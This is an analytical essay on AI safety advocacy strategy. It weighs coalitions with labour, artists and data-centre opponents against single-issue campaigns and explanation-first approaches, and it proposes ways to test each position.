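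McCoy thinks safety campaigners will never match the industry's money and political influence by persuasion alone, so they need allies who already have some power over companies and politicians, such as workers and voters. McCoy also borrows a rule from left-wing organising that the people most affected should be at the centre because they will fight hardest. A graduate who can't find work or a woman humiliated by a deepfake has a more immediate reason to come to a meeting than someone who has read an essay about superintelligence.

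John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, reached a similar view after decades in television and video production. He mainly fears extinction, but thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach other people. He gives the example of a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, the teenager spends time on ChatGPT, and the older daughter is thinking of leaving college to work in construction. Sherman wants campaigners to start with any of these worries, and would rather the family heard about AI from a neighbour than from a stranger who uses technical terms.

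This family could get everything it wants without making anyone safer from superintelligence. The data centre could move, the chatbot could get parental controls and the father could win a better contract, all while frontier training continued. Leicht, who opposes a popular movement, expects any bill that tries to address everyone's concerns to leave out extinction risk. Transformer replies that existential risk already comes last among the public's worries about AI, so it may need a coalition to get into a bill at all. That is a good answer to Leicht's objection, but it doesn't show that people who join over a data centre will later help with anything else.

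### One shared demand

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also want as many allies as possible, but only to ban superintelligence. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject suggestions that safety campaigners also oppose AI art and robotic weapons to make the message simply "anti-AI", whatever the merits of those causes. They want help from everyone who supports the ban, including people who like AI art or self-driving cars.

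They therefore reject bundling demands, which would require supporters to accept all of them. They encourage people to work on other AI problems, but separately, because "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity".

Their model is the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Each country saw the other as a terrible threat but treated nuclear war as a different kind of danger. The two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperated on treaties while opposing each other on much else. Similarly, an illustrator suing the maker of an image generator could support a superintelligence ban alongside someone who uses the generator every evening.

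However, both superpowers knew that nuclear weapons worked, because both had tested them. Many labour campaigners don't believe in superintelligence, so to them a ban would protect against something imaginary. They might sign a statement, since that takes little effort, but a union has little reason to spend its lobbying budget on a ban.

Combining two demands in one bill can help when a demand lacks the votes to pass alone. Suppose a legislature has 100 members. Thirty care most about banning superintelligence, another 30 care most about paying artists, and the other 40 oppose both. If the first two groups accept each other's demands, a combined bill gets 60 votes, while a bill that only one group supports gets 30. But if ten of those 60 vote no because they object to one of the demands, the combined bill gets 50 votes and fails.

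A coalition helps less when a demand is already popular. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 69 percent of voters supported prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe. If legislators voted the same way, adding payment for artists to the proposal could only put that majority at risk. But no legislature has passed such a ban, which suggests that politicians treat it more like the weak demand in the example. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right about opinion polls but too optimistic about how much legislators will do for a cause that few voters rank first.

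### No mass movement

Leicht argued against a popular AI safety movement in September 2025. People join movements for a broad idea and a few specific demands, and changing those demands later can feel like betrayal, but AI safety policy has to change whenever the technology does. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could count deaths and see what still needed fixing. AI safety campaigners have no such count, since a lower chance of extinction looks the same as a higher one until it is too late.

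A movement in that position would be easy to take over. Leicht expects that most members would join because of more popular causes, such as anger at technology companies and worries about inequality, and that these causes would then determine what the movement did.

Leicht also fears that safety policy could lose the public support it already has. When 5,000 people complain to a senator about AI, the senator cares less about their votes than about the many other voters who may feel the same. If the senator learns that a donor recruited them, he or she can dismiss the complaints as astroturfing, a paid campaign made to look spontaneous. Leicht thinks the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine.

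Sherman wrote to Leicht that he found this shocking. He said that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who talks about a danger to everyone's children, and that people believe their neighbours far more than they believe experts. Leicht replied that he didn't object to people getting involved, only to strategic efforts to involve them. This distinction is consistent but hard to apply, because movements that arise spontaneously also hire organisers once they have money.

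Another reader questioned Leicht's use of the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union as evidence that a movement built on one demand can't transfer its support to others. The reader pointed out that much the same coalition had since reassembled under the same leader, with new demands and the complaint that elites had thwarted the old one. Movements can evidently change their demands, though the reader doubted that this usually leads to good policy.

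The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that safety groups were signing up online content creators to warn about AI, and one eight-week programme trains creators to do this. Leicht had advised against exactly this kind of recruitment. But opponents of data centres, who mostly organised themselves, faced the same accusation when figures on the right suggested that Chinese business interests were funding their protests. Merchant told Kelly Hayes in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted* that he thought the charge hadn't stuck because the protesters so obviously came from both parties. Genuine support may therefore be a good defence against such accusations, as Leicht says, but it doesn't prevent them.

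Leicht also predicted that opponents would blame everyone in AI safety for a movement's worst members. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. According to NonZero Newsletter, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, connected the attack to the "dark view of humanity" held by "the Doomers".

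This fits the prediction, except that there was no mass movement at the time, so staying small hadn't protected anyone. A broad alliance might still be held responsible for more, because a week earlier there had been an armed attack on the home of an Indianapolis politician who supported a data centre.

Spokespeople are also a risk. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language.

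Leicht would prefer narrow organisations that each speak for one group on one issue to a movement. His model is Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with legislation against child sexual abuse material. He suggests similar organisations for labour, and for artists on copyright. Such organisations would be harder to capture, and a scandal in one would do less damage to the rest.

This is the closest Leicht comes to a coalition with content and labour campaigners. He likes these groups partly because outsiders wouldn't see them as mainly concerned with safety. But if safety donors quietly funded an artists' group, that would be astroturfing too. A group that really represented artists might accept a licensing deal that did nothing to restrict frontier training.

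### Explanation first

Some safety campaigners would rather spend their time explaining the danger than building a coalition or avoiding one. One person made this case in reply to Miller's point about joint protests, arguing that people need to understand that companies really are trying to build superintelligence, that nobody has a reliable way to control its motives, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to stop alone.

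AI safety concerns are hard to explain because listeners, even those who work at AI companies, often imagine a much more competent chatbot. The danger comes from a system that can do science by itself and outmanoeuvre people. Talking about present harms can therefore distract from that danger, unless those harms are connected to the problem of control.

The argument depends on the policies in question. Those mentioned in the reply include forbidding private individuals to own more than eight GPUs and negotiating an international pause with China. People tired of fake recipes won't accept the confiscation of a neighbour's computers as a remedy. They would accept such measures only if they thought the alternative might be far worse. According to the same reply, though, a big coalition would make more sense if there were a feasible policy that would help a lot and only needed more supporters.

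People support some safety measures, such as a "kill switch", without worrying about catastrophe, and ControlAI has persuaded many British parliamentarians to sign its statement. But supporting a kill switch or signing a statement requires little of a person, so neither is much evidence that people would accept limits on private computers. They may well need an explanation before they accept those.

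Explanation also takes time. Anyone who expects superintelligence within two years may prefer the quicker alliances that Barnett's exception allows.

### Why labour critics keep their distance

Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

*A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) describes the wide frame, a machine that English factory owners used in the early 1800s to make stockings. Skilled workers knitted each stocking in one piece, while the wide frame produced pieces of cloth that less skilled workers could stitch together. These stockings fell apart sooner but were faster to make, and the skilled workers lost their livelihoods to a machine that wasn't much of a technical advance.

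Merchant sees the same thing happening with AI. Illustrators told him they had lost work on internal presentations and company magazines, where a picture perhaps 60 or 70 percent as good will do. An employer can also mention AI to discourage workers from asking for a raise, even if AI can't yet do their jobs. If technology harms workers in these ways, how powerful it may become is a secondary question, and a politician who dwells on superintelligence seems to be changing the subject.

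Merchant also told Hayes that the safety faction isn't really concerned about immediate harms. This is unfair to McCoy but describes many safety campaigners reasonably well.

Merchant would like a different coalition, between workers and opponents of data centres. In Monterey Park, just outside Los Angeles, people from the entertainment industry joined health care workers, homeowners and students to oppose a data centre. They stopped it, and the city later banned all data centres. Merchant wants unions to organise around AI in the same way, though he finds that some of their leaders are afraid of looking like Luddites. A coalition like this can attract supporters without the help of safety campaigners.

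Other critics reject existential risk as industry hype, a suspicion that is several years old. Merchant was still a columnist at the Los Angeles Times when he discussed it with Justin Hendrix in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI*.

A sharper version comes from Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*. Emily Bender is a linguist, Alex Hanna directs research at an institute that studies AI's effects on society, and Maréchal works on technology policy. They discuss a panel on extinction that Sanders held with Krueger and with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Their objections go well beyond hype:

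- **Responsibility.** Maréchal points out that people who negotiate over nuclear weapons treat the bombs as objects that humans build and use. Sanders's panel put the agency in the AI instead. Hanna thinks this lets off the officials and executives who decide which critical systems to connect to AI.
- **Alliances.** Sanders opposes the technology companies, and safety campaigners are fighting some of the same people. Maréchal calls it a fallacy to conclude that the two should be friends.
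- **Money.** Many safety campaigners come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that funded much of the early safety research. Maréchal says effective altruists are pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, which gives people in Washington a motive to find the alliance sensible.

Recent evidence contradicts the hosts' low opinion of what AI can do. Bender describes AI agents as text generators connected to other software so that they take "random actions". But agents have solved decades-old mathematical problems and write most of the leading companies' code, which they couldn't do by acting at random. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, the policy writer Dean Ball suggests that some people on the left resist this evidence because they see the industry as shallow and its leaders as thieves. Bender,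 in turn, suspects that Sanders enjoys the idea of saving humanity. Neither guess about motives is evidence of whether superintelligence is dangerous.

The point about responsibility holds even if AI is powerful. If an AI escaped control, somebody would have built it, and somebody else would have decided not to stop them. Safety campaigners can agree with this, since a ban on superintelligence would apply to companies. McCoy's complaint about unaccountable executives is similar to Maréchal's, although they disagree about the alliance.

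The distrust of donors has a factual basis in the history that Landau-Taylor (2025) recounts in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruism, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI citing concerns about alignment, and soon took $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose head was a leading effective altruist donor until his arrest for fraud.

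Some safety researchers are themselves uncomfortable with this history. Daniel Filan, quoted by Transformer, compared it to discovering that people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

None of this shows that today's campaigners secretly want the AI companies to succeed, and several want them to shut down. But a union official who learns that Anthropic gave $20 million to the safety side's election network has good reason to ask whose interests the network serves. Safety groups could respond by publishing their donors and refusing money from AI companies. Groups that already do both deserve more of the official's trust than the movement as a whole.

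### When allies use one word for different aims

A coalition may avoid these arguments by choosing a name or slogan that everybody likes. If its members use the same word for different aims, they have formed what safety researchers call a conflationary alliance. *Conflationary Alliances*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of justice. People disagree about what justice is but agree that it is good, so they can campaign for it together.

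The idea came out of about 30 informal conversations on what people mean by "consciousness". Participants gave 17 different answers, ranging from the ability to examine one's own thoughts to the feeling of being awake, and more than 80 percent of participants seemed surprised to hear the other answers. These numbers are rough because the interviewer reported them from memory. Still, people with any of these definitions can agree that conscious beings deserve protection.

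When a coalition grows because its members understand its demands differently, they have a reason not to clear up the confusion. Suppose a coalition demands "safe AI". Safety campaigners mean a model that can't escape human control, parents mean a chatbot that won't harm their children, and actors mean a voice generator that won't copy them. A company could add an age check and a voice filter and truthfully announce that its AI was now safer. The parents and actors might then leave the coalition, and the safety campaigners would have publicly supported a campaign that achieved nothing they wanted.

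Safety campaigners have already lost control of several terms, according to Landau-Taylor. People worried about extinction called their field "AI safety" until other groups began to use the name for smaller problems. They switched to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened. Yudkowsky then proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism" to make the meaning clear, but few people adopted it.

An alliance between people with different motives isn't necessarily conflationary. Yudkowsky and Soares want allies who agree on the one thing to ban and know that they disagree about AI art. The musicians and safety groups who opposed the ban on state AI laws all wanted senators to delete the same clause. Conflation does the most damage when allies have to write something new. A coalition could find out early whether its members agree by drafting two pages of a bill and seeing who still wants to sign.

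### Does joining mean repeating false claims?

Allies also bring their own arguments, and some may be wrong. Almost two-thirds of the speakers at the Howell Township meeting mentioned water, according to Understanding AI. Masley disputes many of the popular claims about water, and people often ask him why he doesn't just go along with those claims for the sake of AI safety.

He refuses partly because safety campaigners already ask the public to believe something extraordinary. If they mislead people about something as easy to check as water use, nobody should trust their claims about superintelligence, which the public can't check. He also worries that bad statistics would attract people who don't check statistics, when the movement will need good judgement about a very uncertain problem.

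Masley's broader reason is that he might be wrong about AI. He imagines someone in the 1930s who realises that nuclear weapons are possible but doesn't know how countries will behave once they have them. If this person wins support by trickery, opponents have an excuse to do the same. By the time the weapons exist, people have split into hostile camps and can't adjust to what is happening.

Some false claims work directly against AI safety. Masley has met many people who avoided chatbots because they thought each question did serious environmental harm, so they never saw how quickly the models were improving, which he considers the easiest argument for taking AI risk seriously. People who believe AI is a useless waste of water also find it harder to believe that it could be powerful enough to be dangerous.

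The objection doesn't stop a safety campaigner from working with a neighbour who is wrong about water, since the campaigner can talk about electricity bills instead. Masley himself wants to talk to such people as intelligent friends who have got one question wrong, and he knows of no safety group that spreads the false claims. The harder case is a group that stays silent while a crowd cheers a statistic the group knows is false, because the group benefits from the falsehood without repeating it.

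Safety campaigners may have to ask for the public's trust several times over the coming years, so they have more to lose from dishonesty than a group that wants to stop one building. One of Masley's admirers admitted that it is hard to show that honesty helps, since people make things up about effective altruists anyway. That may be true when only a single vote is at stake.

Masley goes further and says that residents who knew all the costs and benefits would usually choose to allow the data centres. This is a guess about what residents value. A farmer who wants quiet fields more than tax revenue hasn't made a factual mistake, and a safety campaigner can support that farmer in good conscience.

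Coalition partners should also be honest about their motives. If safety donors pay for an artist's lawsuit because they hope it will drag on, they should say so before the artist has to decide whether to accept a settlement. A union leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy but backs a ban on it for the publicity should be equally frank with safety campaigners.

### How divided researchers treat each other

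Academics have a similar divide between AI safety and AI ethics, and they have left a written record of it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways in which the fields can deal with each other:

| Approach | What it involves | What it can gain | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other field | Brings hidden assumptions into the open | Personal attacks and caricature |
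| Disengagement | Ignoring the other field's arguments | Time for one's own work; less political trouble over funding | Stereotypes go unchallenged |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Sharing conferences and forums but keeping separate agendas | A united front towards regulators | Nobody works on problems that fall between the fields |
| Critical bridging | Stating disagreements openly while working on shared problems | Joint standards, tests and proposals | Can weaken a policy where the fields' aims really conflict |

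One study used an AI model to classify 3,555 research papers from before mid-July 2025, about half on AI safety and half on AI ethics. It found that 95.4 percent did not engage with the other field. Of the rest, 72 papers showed coexistence, 59 bridging and 32 confrontation. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, while safety papers were nearly twice as likely to attempt bridging.

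Disengagement here doesn't necessarily mean hostility, since a paper on image-recognition errors may have no reason to discuss another field. The smaller categories are also uncertain. When the researchers classified 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate at first (Cohen's kappas of 0.48 and 0.38 on the two scales). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their answers.

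The London march looks like an example of coexistence, since two groups marched on the same street but made separate demands. Bender and Hanna's podcast is an example of confrontation, though it raised a good question about who is responsible for what AI does. Bridging would require safety, content and labour campaigners to write something together.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest public oversight as one subject for joint work. Of the 38 safety papers that tried to bridge the two fields, 13 discussed topics such as independent audits and incident reports, but only one of the 21 ethics papers did. Campaigners could draft an audit rule that covers both dangerous abilities and the sources of training data, which would give both safety groups and artists something they want.

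The study is less useful for assessing the labour left's objections. It covers researchers, who seldom have a job or contract at stake in the argument. It also leaves out funding and cases where the two fields' aims are incompatible, which are Maréchal's main concerns. It doesn't test whether bridging papers lead to better policy than other papers.

### What evidence would help to decide?

Campaigners could test several of these positions. The case for a broad movement depends on how many people stay once their own problem is solved. Suppose 1,000 people read a leaflet about jobs and 60 join a campaign, while another 1,000 read about extinction and ten join. A year later, the campaign asks them all to lobby for limits on frontier training. If nine of the ten who joined over extinction agree, the jobs leaflet has done better only if more than nine of its 60 recruits (15 percent) also agree.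 Message tests so far have measured people's first reactions, not whether recruits later support a different goal.

To test bundling, researchers could randomly split a sample, presenting half with a superintelligence ban alone and half with the same ban plus payment for artists and a data centre moratorium. They should ask people whether they approve, and also ask them to do something that takes effort, such as phoning a representative. Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong about bundling if the package persuaded more people to call than the ban alone did.

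Leicht's fear of astroturfing is harder to test because politicians rarely explain why they ignored a petition. But researchers could show legislators' staff the same petition and tell half the staff that a safety donor had paid for the campaign. If both groups took the petition about equally seriously, Leicht's argument would be much weaker. His prediction of capture will take longer to check. One sign of capture would be safety groups spending most of their money on data centres and child protection a few years after joining those campaigns.

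The argument for explaining the risk before forming a coalition relies on the prediction that people who understand why a superintelligence might be hard to control will accept much stricter rules than people who merely dislike AI. A survey could test this by measuring people's understanding of the risk and their dislike of AI, then asking whether they would accept the limit of eight GPUs. If understanding made no difference, campaigners would have little reason to explain the risk before forming a coalition.

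Unions could test Merchant's warning by asking some of their members whether they support a job-protection bill and others whether they support the same bill with a superintelligence ban added. A large drop in support would show that a joint bill could hurt labour. Merchant spoke only of certain people on the labour left, who may be more hostile to the idea than the average truck driver or nurse.
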